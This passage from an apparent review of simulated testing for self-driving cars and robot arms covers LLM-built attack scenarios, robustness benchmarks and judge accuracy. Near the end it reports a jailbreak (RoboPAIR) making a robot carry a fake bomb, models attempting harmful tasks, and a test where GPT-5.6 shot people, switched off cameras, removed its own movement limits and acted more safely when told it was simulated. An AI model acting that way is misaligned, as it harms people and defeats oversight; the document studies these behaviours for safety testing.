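Several testing systems already divide the work similarly. In *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026), which covers packaged engineering simulations and not specifically driving, the model writes test goals and plans, and Latin hypercube sampling then picks the numbers. The same plans, configuration and random seed always produce the same scenarios, so another engineer can repeat the test. The generated tests were as good at detecting faults as tests written by hand.

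In *AnchorDrive* (2026), a language model drives the vehicles into a risky encounter described in words. The method then keeps a few key points from their paths, and a diffusion model redraws the rest to resemble real driving.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the model the even narrower job of drafting a formal statement of who does what and when, such as "the other car cuts in, and then the tested car responds". Software checks the statement, works out which vehicle each clause may move, and solves for the attack and the response in the right order. Independent checks found that 203 of the 204 scenarios the system accepted were valid. When the researchers removed the ordering, 41% of the cut-ins turned into collisions with a car that hadn't reacted, which are weak evidence of how well it responds. The system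 generates dangerous situations but doesn't yet adapt its attacks to search for the particular weaknesses of the planner under test.

### LLM-attacker

*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to decide which vehicles in a recorded traffic scene should attack the tested car. The model, the small 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, wrote a function that ranked the vehicles. The researchers ran the attacks in a simulator and gave the success rate back to the model, which analysed and rewrote the function. A separate forecasting network proposed paths for the chosen attackers, and the program selected the paths most likely to cause a collision.

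The comparison used scenes from Waymo's public driving data. One baseline chose attackers at random, another chose those with the shortest time-to-collision, and a third used a formula for the danger each moving vehicle poses. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a collision. In the first column, the tested car repeated its recorded path and couldn't react, while in the others a trained policy drove it.

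| Method of choosing attackers | One attacker, recorded path | One attacker, trained policy | Two attackers, trained policy | Five attackers, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.1% | 22.1% | 26.9% | 36.9% |
| Shortest time-to-collision | 54.2% | 37.9% | 45.4% | 54.0% |
| Danger formula | 57.7% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 54.8% |
| LLM-attacker | 63.5% | 45.0% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

Against the trained policy, the language model's function beat the best simple rule by about seven percentage points with one attacker and by about five points with two attackers. With five attackers, it only matched the danger formula. Choosing the right vehicles matters less when a method can choose more of them.

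The function also had the advantage of being rewritten, while the rules stayed fixed. Each round of rewriting took an average of 4.4 hours, including 2.3 hours of simulation. A stronger baseline would give the danger formula the same simulation time and use an ordinary optimiser to tune its weights.

Mei and colleagues then trained driving policies on the attacks. In 100 ordinary scenes kept out of training, a policy trained only on recorded traffic crashed 22.6% of the time, and one that had also trained against two LLM-chosen attackers crashed 8.8% of the time. When the danger formula chose the two attackers instead, the crash rate was 19.5%. These results are better evidence than the crash rates in the attacked scenes, because the language model's function had also chosen the attackers in those scenes.

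### AGENTS-LLM

*AGENTS-LLM* (Yao, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can turn instructions into difficult scenarios as well as a person can. Its agents recreated 50 scenarios that experts had made by adding obstacles such as jaywalkers, accident sites and roadworks to recorded traffic. One agent edited the scene. Some versions of the system let it call a function to look up positions along a lane, and some added other agents to check its work and request corrections.

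Nine driving experts compared pairs of scenario pictures 5,760 times without knowing who or what had created them. On the Elo scale, used to rank chess players, the handmade scenarios scored 1042 and those from GPT-4o scored 1039. This small gap means the experts preferred each about half the time. A leading planner averaged 49.6 out of 100 on the GPT-4o scenarios, 51.9 on the handmade ones and 90.8 on ordinary traffic.

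But people had put much of the expertise into the instructions. One specified a parked vehicle about 21.4 m ahead and up to 1.5 m to the left of the lane's centre. People had chosen the danger and the numbers, and the model translated them. It did not search for failures or receive information about how the planner performed.

The researchers found translation errors in five of the GPT-4o scenarios, 15 from Gemini 1.5 Flash and 16 from Llama 3.1 70B, including overlapping vehicles and a pedestrian who faced away from the road. The planner scored 53.5 on Gemini's scenarios and 54.0 on Llama's. These scores hardly reflect the errors, so a low score doesn't show that a scenario is correct. The lookup function made the smaller models' placements more accurate.

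### Language models against classical search

No 2026 study appears to have compared a language model with a classical search on the same simulation budget. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) comes closest. It compares its system with PAFOT, a genetic algorithm (a form of evolutionary search), and with ChatScene, which writes scenarios with a language model but doesn't learn from the results.

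The tested car drives on a simulated highway with two other cars for up to 60 seconds. Teach-to-Crash and PAFOT divide the space around the tested car into the same grid. In Teach-to-Crash, a small "student" model gives each of the other cars a speed and a grid position for every ten-second segment. A stronger "teacher" model advises the student when the collision rate or the time to collision stops improving. These are the results with a speed limit of 60 mph, averaged over ten runs.

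| | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that ended in a collision | 91.1% | 77.7% | 52.4% |
| Collisions per simulated hour | 128 | 162 | 42 |
| Collisions counted as distinct, per run | 405 | 236 | 199 |
| Collisions labelled avoidable | 39.8% | 30.9% | 23.6% |
| Avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios | 36.7 | 24.0 | 12.4 |

The published ratios imply about 450 scenarios per run for Teach-to-Crash, 470 for PAFOT and 380 for ChatScene. Simulated time also differed, because an episode ends at the collision. PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour, a difference that was statistically significant at a lower speed but could be due to chance at this one (p = 0.063). Ghazal and colleagues don't report how long the language models took or what they cost, so a tester with a fixed budget can't tell from the study which method to choose.

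It also doesn't show that the teacher helps. The researchers point out that scenarios written with its advice caused 77% of the collisions at 60 mph, but made up 78% of all the scenarios. The student caused collisions slightly more often without advice, in 92.6% of scenarios compared with 90.8%. The system calls the teacher only when the search has stalled, so this difference isn't evidence against the teacher.

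*Bug2Scenario* (2026) uses equal budgets, but compares two ways of using language models, its own method and direct generation. Both start from known failures of driving software and try to write new scenarios that fail for the same cause. In 180 attempts each, Bug2Scenario triggered 94 failures and direct generation 87. When people strictly checked whether the causes matched, the counts fell to 65 and 53, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Including partial matches, the counts were 99 and 80 (p = 0.011).

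### Why a high failure count can mislead

A search that finds one weakness tends to return to it, because small changes to a scenario that caused a failure usually produce another failure. Ghazal and colleagues suspect that some PAFOT runs repeatedly placed a car right next to the tested one, which produced a burst of almost instant collisions. Many such collisions may require only one repair.

Counting distinct failures helps only if the definition of "distinct" is sensible. In *Teach-to-Crash*, two collisions count as distinct if either of the other cars differs in grid position or 10-mph speed band in any of the six segments. The average collision at 60 mph came after 17 seconds, during the second segment. Two collisions can therefore count as distinct because their instructions differ for later segments that never ran, so the 405 distinct collisions do not represent 405 separate weaknesses.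 Checking causes by hand, as in *Bug2Scenario*, takes longer but gives a count closer to the number of repairs needed.

Harder settings can also raise the failure count, as the crowded layouts may have done when Hodge and colleagues compared their agent with random generation. Opponents who behave as no real person would can raise it too. Mei and colleagues checked for this by comparing the attackers' accelerations with recorded ones. Their method had the lowest rate of abnormal jerks, 1.8%, though the danger formula matched the real accelerations more closely. But a smooth manoeuvre can still be implausible, such as a gradual swerve into an oncoming car.

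Some collisions are also beyond the robot's control. Ghazal and colleagues label a collision avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the tested car had 5 m of space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. They chose these limits themselves and call the label weak evidence. Their formula gives a stopping distance of about 57 m at 60 mph, with no allowance for reaction time. It can label a collision avoidable when another car hits the tested car from behind and the road ahead is clear, even though braking would make things worse.

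When the researchers lowered the tested car's speed by 20%, the share of crashes counted as avoidable rose from 39.8% to 80.3% for Teach-to-Crash and from 23.6% to 78.7% for ChatScene, but stayed at about 31% for PAFOT. Whether a crash counts as avoidable can therefore depend on how fast the car was going beforehand, and a two-second window does not cover the earlier choice of speed.

The warehouse robot has the same problem. If the worker appears 0.5 m ahead while the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, braking can't prevent the collision. If the robot had slowed to 0.5 m/s before the corner, it would have stopped within 0.24 m on the dry floor and 0.32 m on the wet one. The mistake was entering the corner too fast, before the worker was visible, so a tester who looks only at the last moments would wrongly discard the test as unfair. The engineer should keep the failure and add a speed limit at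 blind corners.

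## What have such tests found in robots that handle objects and follow instructions?

Most of the searches described so far changed how vehicles and people move. A robot arm at a kitchen counter may fail even when nothing around it moves, because a command is worded differently, the camera has shifted or a bottle has a slightly narrower neck. Its testers therefore vary the wording of commands, the shapes of objects, the camera's position, the lighting, the clutter on the table and the people standing nearby.

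Many of these robots run on vision-language-action models. OpenVLA, for example, is an open language model with about 7 billion parameters and an image network attached. It converts the camera image and the written instruction into tokens, the small units that language models process, then predicts tokens that represent gripper movements. Other models output a short stretch of continuous motion instead. Developers train these models mainly on recordings of robots doing tasks correctly.

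A model trained this way may not use all of its inputs. If every recording from one kitchen shows the arm picking up the soup from the same spot, a model can copy them all without using the instruction or even recognising the soup.

### Rewording the command

In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) changed only the words of the robot's instructions. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They gave GPT-4o, a model that reads images and text, a picture of the robot's surroundings and a short task name such as "open drawer", and asked it for commands that a person might plausibly use but that would challenge the robot. A program ran each command in a simulator and added the ones the robot failed to carry out to the next prompt as examples. To avoid near-copies, the program had GPT-4o write five sets of commands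 each time and kept the most varied set.

On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, a policy called 3D-Diffuser succeeded 90% of the time with the benchmark's own commands but only 53% with the new ones. On another benchmark, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. RLBench builds its commands from templates, and the researchers suspect that this left the policy unprepared for ordinary phrasing. OpenVLA, which is about 35 times as large, picked up a Coke can in 76% of runs with the standard command and 31% with the new ones. It succeeded with "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but failed with "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can". The researchers found no pattern that a user could rely on to work out which phrases to avoid.

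Some failures may be due to flaws in the test. The researchers relied on the prompt to keep the commands faithful to the task, but one of the worst-scoring commands for pushing something into a drawer was only to find the drawer and open it, so a robot that obeyed would fail the test.

### Small changes to familiar scenes

*LIBERO-Plus* made seven kinds of change to scenes from LIBERO, a robot-arm benchmark, and tested ten models on the altered scenes. In the original scenes, the models succeeded in 76.5% to 97.6% of runs. The average drops below come from each model's published results.

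| What changed | Average drop (percentage points) | Worst model's success rate | Best model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position or angle of the main camera | 62 | 0.3% | 66.4% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 4.1% | 50.3% |
| Noise or blur in the images | 40 | 12.2% | 79.4% |
| Objects moved or added | 30 | 31.6% | 77.1% |
| Lighting | 30 | 4.4% | 91.6% |
| Wording of the command | 25 | 26.8% | 83.6% |
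| Textures of table and background | 23 | 14.5% | 92.5% |

A camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot when testers moved the main camera. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded 59.7% of the time with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. Three models still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks when the main camera's picture was black. When both pictures were black, the success rate fell to almost zero.

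Extra objects on the table had little effect on half of the models, but success fell sharply when testers moved the object the robot had to pick up. The researchers conclude that the models had learned where the object usually is, which fits the memorization that Zhou and colleagues found with LIBERO-PRO.

Memorization is a less convincing explanation for the camera results. A policy trained on views of the table from only one angle has had no chance to learn how the image changes from another. If the owner bolts the camera down and recalibrates it after every knock, a shifted view may even fall outside the operational design domain, the conditions the robot is designed to work in. For a home robot, though, shifted views are within that domain.

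The modest drop for reworded commands is weak evidence that the robots understood them. When the researchers deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before in one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and clearly worse only in the group with long tasks. The model had been ignoring the text, which also explains why robot arms continued the old task after testers named a new target. A test of wording therefore needs both pairs of commands that mean the same thing and pairs in which a one-word difference should change the action, because a robot that ignores language will pass the first kind and fail the second.

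### Newer policies

By October 2026, the best policies coped much better with these changes. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 87.8% of the altered LIBERO-Plus scenes, 2.1 percentage points more than the next best policy, and in 98.2% of the original ones. It succeeded 96.2% of the time when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, while none of the ten earlier models exceeded 50.3%. But the changes raised its failure rate almost sevenfold, from 1.8% to 12.2%, and it did not yet handle moved cameras or large rearrangements of the scene reliably. Developers have known the seven kinds of change since 2025 and can choose designs that handle them, so a new kind of change might cause a larger drop.

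Gains also depend on the network a policy is built on. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared a new type of policy with a baseline on the same 1,506 altered tasks, with one run per task. When both used the Ovis-U1 network, the new policy succeeded where the baseline failed in 71 of the tasks with a changed camera, and the reverse happened in nine. When both used the Wan network, the counts were 31 and 28, which is no real difference.

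*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures how much each policy's score drops from unaltered to altered scenes, using the same test software for both. Without that comparison, a score of 60% with a moved camera could be a drop from 62% or from 97%.

### Edited pictures, checked on a real arm

The LIBERO results all come from simulation. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a real robot arm's failures from edited photographs. They used two policies, both trained on more than 3,000 recorded grasps at a table with a pink background. An operator marked the object to grasp in the image, so the experiment didn't involve commands in words.

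An image editor alters photographs from ordinary runs, for example by making the light blue or adding a person beside the table. Another model discards edits that don't match the request. The policy never moves the arm through the edited scene. Instead, a program examines the policy's internal representation of each picture and measures its distance from those of ordinary training pictures. A picture beyond a threshold counts as an anomaly, and the program then calculates:

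predicted success rate = 1 − share of pictures that are anomalies

The researchers set the threshold so that the formula gives the right answer for ordinary scenes. Both policies succeed in those scenes about 65% of the time, so the threshold has to classify about 35% of ordinary pictures as anomalies.

They then made twelve changes to the real scene and ran each policy at least 20 times under each change, for more than 500 trials in total. The method ranked the changes fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Its predicted success rates were wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With so few real runs per change and 100 edited pictures, chance alone could produce an average error of about 10 points, so the first error is about as small as this experiment could measure, but the second is a real shortfall.

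Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while having a person close to the table made hardly any difference. The second result covers only whether the arm grasped the object, not how near it came to the person.

The researchers picked the three conditions with the worst predicted performance and recorded about an hour of extra demonstrations in each. After further training, success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose in other lighting and background conditions where they had recorded no new demonstrations.

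The method can't find weaknesses that don't show in a picture. A full steel bottle looks the same as an empty one, so editing an image can't reveal that the gripper will drop the full one. Majumdar and colleagues suggest physics simulation for such cases.

### Altered shapes

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, used a physics simulator to search for shapes that a robot can't handle. Let M be the 3D model of an ordinary object and D_θ(M) the same object after the program has moved some points on its surface by the amounts θ. If J is the success rate of the policy π in the simulator, the search looks for

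θ* = arg min J(π, D_θ(M))

among shapes that are still physically plausible. A model that reads images and text proposes which points to move, and software bends the surface smoothly around them. The search works much like the evolutionary methods described earlier, and runs the policy on each shape from many starting poses. The model that proposes the points chose poorly for industrial parts such as USB connectors, so for those an engineer can pick the points by hand.

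The tasks were gripping household objects, inserting connectors and opening drawers. None of the policies took instructions in words. On a real robot arm, the success rate fell from 90% with the ordinary object to as low as 22.5% with an altered one. In the published examples, a bottle slipped out of the gripper, and a USB plug twisted in the gripper as it met the socket. After further training on a shape it had failed with, the policy succeeded up to 90% of the time with a physical object of that shape.

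This is strong evidence that the simulator found genuine weaknesses. However, "as little as" describes the worst case, and the search doesn't estimate how often a worn or dented object would have such a shape. The retraining result covers only shapes the policy had practised on, so a second search would be needed to find out whether new failures are harder to find after retraining.

Goel and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when it cuts the success rate by half or more, so the word refers to jammed plugs and dropped bottles, not to injuries.

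### Failing at a task, causing damage and choosing harm

A robot arm that can't open a drawer usually hurts no one, but a test that only checks whether the drawer opened will record a success even if the arm sweeps a glass onto the floor. Karnik and colleagues looked for such damage in simulated scenes and found that a robot knocked objects off the table after being told to turn a blue object ten degrees and keep it in place. A filter for dangerous commands would have allowed this harmless command, as well as the request that led the arm in the Veo tests to close a laptop on a pair of scissors. Karnik and colleagues give examples of this behaviour but don't report how often it occurs.

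A robot can also do harm when it correctly carries out a bad decision. This risk has grown as developers let general-purpose language models control robots. In 2024, a method called RoboPAIR bypassed a model's safeguards and made a four-legged robot carry a fake bomb into a crowd. Researchers quoted in Hackster's *All Popular LLMs "Unsafe for Use in General-Purpose Robots," Researchers Warn* found that every language model they tested accepted at least one seriously harmful robot task or rated it feasible, though a feasibility rating is much weaker evidence of danger than an attempt at the task.

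In September 2026, Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots, published RoboHarm, a test that directly measured attempts at dangerous tasks on real robot arms, without tricks to get past the safeguards. Three models each received five tasks 20 times, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster or pouring liquids labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Two were general-purpose language models, and the third, MolmoAct2, was built for robots. Tom's Hardware reported the results in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

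| Model | Safety refusals (of 100) | Attempts (of 100) | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

The headline's 97% matches GPT-6 Astra alone. Across all three models, the share was 83%.

MolmoAct2 completed the fewest harmful tasks but never refused one. Better motor skills would make it more dangerous, so ranking these models only by completed harm would be misleading. All 20 of Claude Fable 5.1's refusals came from one task, stabbing a baby doll. That was the only task with a violent word in the command and the only one with a humanlike target, so the test can't show which of the two triggered the refusals. Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026), a Hungarian news report, adds that Robocurve used a single wording for each task. That is a serious limitation, given the results with reworded commands.

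### The armed delivery robot

An experiment published on the discussion site LessWrong on 30 November 2026 put five language models in charge of a simulated delivery robot that carried a parcel and a gun. Nobody told the models to use the gun. The experiment's figures are available here only second-hand, from Actualno's *Тест* (2026), a Bulgarian news report that also reproduces a social-media summary with the same numbers.

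Each model faced three situations 30 times each, for a total of 450 runs. When a person blocked the robot's way, GPT-5.6 shot at them in 21 of 30 runs. When a man was beating a warehouse worker, GPT-5.6 fired in 13 runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 20. Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra 6.2 didn't use the gun. Fable tried to restrain people physically, while Claude abandoned the delivery and suggested calling the emergency services. In the third situation, which involved a vandal, GPT-5.6 took an employee's access card, entered a restricted area, switched off the cameras and removed the limits on its own movement, none of which the delivery required.

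The two kinds of shooting should be judged differently, because some people would defend force against a man who is beating somebody, but hardly anyone would defend shooting a person for standing in the way.

These figures don't estimate how often a delivery robot would turn violent. Real ones don't normally carry guns, and mentioning a gun in the description may prompt a language model to produce a story in which it is used. Running the same situations with a different tool in place of the gun would help separate this effect from a general tendency to use force.

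GPT-5.6 also behaved differently when told that the events were simulated. In the situation with the beaten worker, it fired in seven of ten runs when it wasn't told this and in one of ten when it was. Those 20 runs appear to be among the 30 in which it fired 13 times, which would leave five shootings in the other ten. If so, the overall rate of 43% combines different prompts and understates how often the model fired when it wasn't told about the simulation.

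The drop is surprising, because a model has less reason to hold back in a simulation, where nobody can get hurt. Perhaps GPT-5.6 had learned to be careful whenever a prompt looks like a test. The extra sentence may also have made it reassess the situation, whatever the sentence said. It may have handled the other runs as possible simulations too, so those runs don't show how it would act if it treated the people as real.

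If the first explanation is right, simulated tests will make some robots look safer than they are, because a language model may recognise a simulator from its images or commands without being told. Testers can't correct for this with a fixed factor, because the change was reported for one model in one situation. The change also doesn't clearly apply to a policy that only maps pictures and short commands to movements.

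Ten runs per group are enough to suggest that the difference is real, but too few to show how large it is. If the wording had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker if the researchers compared several models and situations and this result was reported because it was the most striking. The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 93% for seven shootings in ten runs and 0.3% to 45% for one in ten, so GPT-5.6 might still shoot in almost half of all runs after being told about the simulation.

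A tester could run four prompts about 100 times each, which would narrow each estimate to within roughly ten percentage points: one with no mention of a simulation, one with a sentence calling the events simulated, one with a sentence calling them real, and one with a neutral sentence of the same length. The neutral sentence would show whether any extra text changes the behaviour. More runs wouldn't show how the model behaves with a different attacker, weapon or wording.

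## Does the result of a simulated run hold for the real robot?

A simulation test result showing that a warehouse robot hit a worker can be wrong in three ways. The scenario may be impossible in a real warehouse. The rule or model used to score the run may have recorded a collision even though the robot stopped in time. Or the simulated robot may have behaved differently from the real one, which would have braked harder.

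A reported pass can be wrong for the same reasons. For each source of error, the table gives an example of a false alarm (a test failure that wouldn't happen in reality) and of a missed failure (a real failure in a situation that the robot passed in testing or that the tests never included).

| Source of error | False alarm | Missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The worker walks out of a solid shelf | No test includes a worker who stops halfway |
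| Verdict | The judge takes the worker's shadow on the robot for a collision | The judge doesn't notice the load brushing the worker's arm |
| Simulated behaviour | The simulated floor is more slippery than the real one | The simulated brakes respond sooner than the real ones |

### Impossible scenarios and missing ones

Many search programs vary each parameter separately, although some parameters depend on each other in reality. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which searches for the conditions in which robot arms fail to pick up and place objects, gives mass and size as an example. A tester's ranges might allow a 2 cm cube that weighs 1 kg, which would be more than five times as dense as osmium, the densest metal. If the gripper drops that cube, the test has found a failure that could not happen in real use. The program could choose a size and a material, then calculate the mass from them.

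Simulated tests tend to miss scenarios when their surroundings are simpler than real ones. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports engineers' views on a program that generates tests for mobile robots. Half had no concern about the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the world, and the other half had only marginal concern. Their concerns were sensor noise, moving objects and the tests' use of cubes and cylinders, which are more regular than most real obstacles.

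A lidar that scans at ankle height detects only the four thin legs of a real table, so the robot may drive its load into the tabletop. If the simulator represents every table as a solid box, no run will reproduce this collision. The simulator may have gaps like this despite the engineers' confidence, because they could only compare the tests with failures they already knew about.

### Rules as judges

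A physics simulator records every position, speed and contact, so code can decide whether an episode passed. A clearance rule sets the smallest distance allowed between the robot and a person. It is easy to check, but a robot that passes a person at 0.2 m/s gets the same result as one that passes at the same distance at 2 m/s.

A time-to-collision rule divides the gap by the speed at which it is closing. Suppose the worker stands still in the robot's path, 2.0 m ahead, and the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s. With the reaction time and gentle braking from the earlier example, the robot stops 0.8 m from the worker. But by the end of its 0.3 s reaction time, the gap has shrunk to 1.55 m and the time-to-collision to about one second, so a rule that requires at least 1.5 seconds would raise a false alarm. The same rule would pass a robot that drives alongside the worker only 5 cm away, because that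 gap isn't closing.

Force limits can distinguish a nudge from an injury, which matters for robot arms that have to touch things to do their work. But the limits depend on simulated contacts, some of which don't exist in reality. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a case in which the simulator registered false contacts on top of a rack with a wall less than 5 mm thick, and reversed their direction. But when the researchers removed such errors from the results of eight models on RoboDojo, a benchmark with matching real-world tasks, the ranking of the models stayed the same.

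Rules can also cover the order of events. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote rules such as "close the jar before lifting it" in a formal logic. Software converts each rule into a state machine that checks every step of the episode and records when the robot breaks the rule. The robot arm continues after a violation, so safety is judged separately from task success. Among policies trained for these household tasks, 6% to 21% of successful runs broke a safety rule.

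Policies without that training seemed safe in 78% to 83% of runs. In at least half of those safe runs, however, the arm never touched any of the objects in the task. Peng and colleagues therefore split the overall rate into two parts:

violation rate = share of runs in which the arm touches an object × violation rate in those runs

For one policy, π₀.₅, training raised the share of runs in which the robot did something from 41% to 84%, and cut the share of those runs in which it broke the rules from 54% to 21%. The overall rate of rule-breaking fell from about 22% to 17.5%. For another policy, π₀, the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%, although the robot broke the rules less often in the runs where it did something. Training had mainly made π₀ more active, but a tester who saw only the overall rate would conclude that it had become more careless.

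### Vision-language models as judges

Rules that read positions and contacts don't work on video from a world model or a real robot, because the video doesn't include those measurements. Many developers instead give the video to a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to judge the result. Researchers often measure these judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes labelled correctly and the share of failures labelled correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

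*FailBench* (2026) tested 13 such models on recordings from several kinds of robot. The best averaged 0.77. The models did well when they could infer a failure from which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on physical contact. All five specialised judges that could be compared directly with the general models they were built from did worse.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that a specialised judge of whether robots succeeded reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes from a robot model that also appeared in its training data. On 459 episodes from other laboratories and robots, it separated successes from failures about as well as the general model it came from, so the extra training brought no benefit there.

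The kind of error a judge makes matters as well as the number. The judge in *OSCAR* (2026) agreed with people on 78 of 100 real clips, which were split evenly between successes and failures. It passed only 10% of the failures but rejected about a third of the successes. A tester looking for dangers would prefer this judge to one with the opposite bias, even though its false alarms create more work.

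### Why most alarms can be false when the judge is 99% accurate

People agreed with the judge in the SceneSmith tests more than 99% of the time, but when failures are rare, most of the alarms from a judge that accurate can still be false. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 10,000 episodes, and the judge correctly labels 99% of the failures and 99% of the successes. On average, it flags 49.5 of the 50 failures and 99.5 of the 9,950 successes. About 100 of the roughly 149 alarms are therefore false.

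If the robot failed in half of the 10,000 episodes, the same judge would raise 5,000 alarms, and only 50 would be false. A tester therefore needs to know roughly how common failures are, as well as how accurate the judge is, to decide how far to trust an alarm.

The judge is still useful in the first case, because a person can watch the 149 videos it flagged and find nearly all the real failures. But the share of episodes it flagged, 1.5%, is a bad estimate of the failure rate, which is really 0.5%. The tester can correct for the judge's errors only by knowing its error rates very precisely. If the judge wrongly flagged 1.3% of the successes rather than 1%, the same 149 flagged episodes would include about 19 real failures instead of 50. People would have to check several thousand episodes to tell those two error rates apart.

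If the judge were right about only 77% of each group, the tester would get more than 2,300 alarms, and fewer than 2% of them would be real. The judge would also pass 11 or 12 failures. People who review only the alarms would never see those failures, and a random check of 500 passes would find fewer than one of them on average.

### Friction, delay, sensors and people

Small errors in the simulated physics change a verdict only when an episode is close to the boundary between a pass and a failure. In the earlier example, the robot stops 0.8 m from the worker's path on a dry floor and 0.05 m from it on a wet one. If the real wet floor allows 5% less braking than the simulated one, the robot needs 2.03 m to stop instead of 1.95 m and no longer stops in time. It also stops too late if the simulator leaves out a delay of 0.04 s, perhaps while a camera image waits for processing, because the robot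 travels another 6 cm. On the dry floor, neither error would change the verdict. Searches for failures are designed to find this boundary, so their results depend on such details more than those of ordinary tests do.

Whenever a robot arm grips something, it is close to the boundary between holding the object and dropping it. If the friction is slightly too low, a cup slides out of the gripper, and the rest of the episode is completely different.

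Sensor errors are hard to simulate because they tend to persist from one reading to the next. Suppose the warehouse robot takes ten readings a second and misses the worker in 10% of them. If the simulator adds each error independently, the probability that any given five readings in a row all miss the worker is 1 in 100,000. A real robot that misses someone in dark clothing behind a shelf post will probably miss them again in the next reading, because little has changed. During five missed readings, or half a second, it travels 0.75 m without braking. An agent can correct a constant distance error by adjusting the simulated lidar until it measures the right distance to the shelving, but this doesn't make the simulated robot miss a worker several times in a row as often as the real one does.

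Simulated people usually follow a script. A simulated worker who never reacts to the robot can cause false alarms, as the vehicles in PlannerForge can. If the worker always moves out of the way in time, the test will hide failures, because a real person carrying a large box may not see the robot.

### Why it is easier to rank robots than to predict how often they fail

An early comparison of simulated and real robot arms focused on rankings. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built a simulator called SIMPLER and compared it with real trials, using about 1,500 episodes. To match the arm's movements, they replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed the recorded path. To match its surroundings, they placed photographs of the real background behind the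 simulated objects and corrected the colours and textures.

The arm's appearance strongly affected some policies. Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one corrected set. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and confirmed that Octo-Base was more sensitive to such changes than another policy.

Li and colleagues wanted to compare policies rather than predict how often each would succeed. They introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Google DeepMind later used for its Veo simulator. The MMRV penalises ranking two policies in the wrong order more heavily when their real performance differs more, whereas an ordinary rank correlation treats all such errors alike. For six policies on one of the robots, SIMPLER had an average MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.92.

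A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its errors affect every policy's success rate. If the simulated gripper is too slippery, all the policies drop more objects, but the best one may still drop the fewest. *SimFoundry* (2026) shows how large such errors can be. In a dish-stacking task, three policies succeeded 100%, 100% and 40% of the time in reality, but 34%, 64% and 0% of the time in simulation. The MMRV was still zero, the best possible score. Simulated and real success rates were much closer in *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes in a simulator. The simulator ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, and its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case.

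Rankings become unreliable when the policies are nearly equal, which is a problem for robots that rarely fail. Suppose one robot fails once in 1,000 runs and another once in 100, and the simulator ranks them in the wrong order. A buyer who trusts the simulator will choose the robot that fails ten times as often. Yet the real success rates, 99.9% and 99%, differ by only 0.9 percentage points, so the MMRV is 0.009, which looks excellent. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the Pearson correlation can be unstable when the real success rates are close together.

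### Why agreement on ordinary tasks doesn't cover rare failures

Suppose an engineer runs the same 1,000 scenarios in simulation and on a real robot, and the robot fails five times in each set of runs. If the failures occur in different scenarios, the failure rates match exactly and the results agree in 990 cases, or 99%, even though the simulator predicted none of the real failures.

Simulated results can also correlate well with real ones overall but be far off on particular tasks. *X2Real* (2026) compared a policy's results in a simulated copy of a test booth with its results in the real one. The correlation across tasks was 0.74 for success and 0.84 for partial progress. But the policy put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. The researchers consider the simulator adequate because of the overall correlation, but a developer who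 relied on it for that task would have rejected a policy that usually works.

Agreement on success rates is even weaker evidence that a simulator predicts safety violations correctly. In simulation, two of the policies that Peng and colleagues trained completed almost the same share of tasks, but one broke safety rules about six percentage points more often. Their tests on a physical arm agreed only partly with the simulation, perhaps partly because the real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. They consider the simulation a useful but imperfect guide to real safety problems.

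Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, measured both false alarms and missed failures on a small rover that steers by camera. They searched in simulation for patches of image noise that would make the rover leave its course. They then tested 60 noise patterns once each on the real rover, including 30 that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not.

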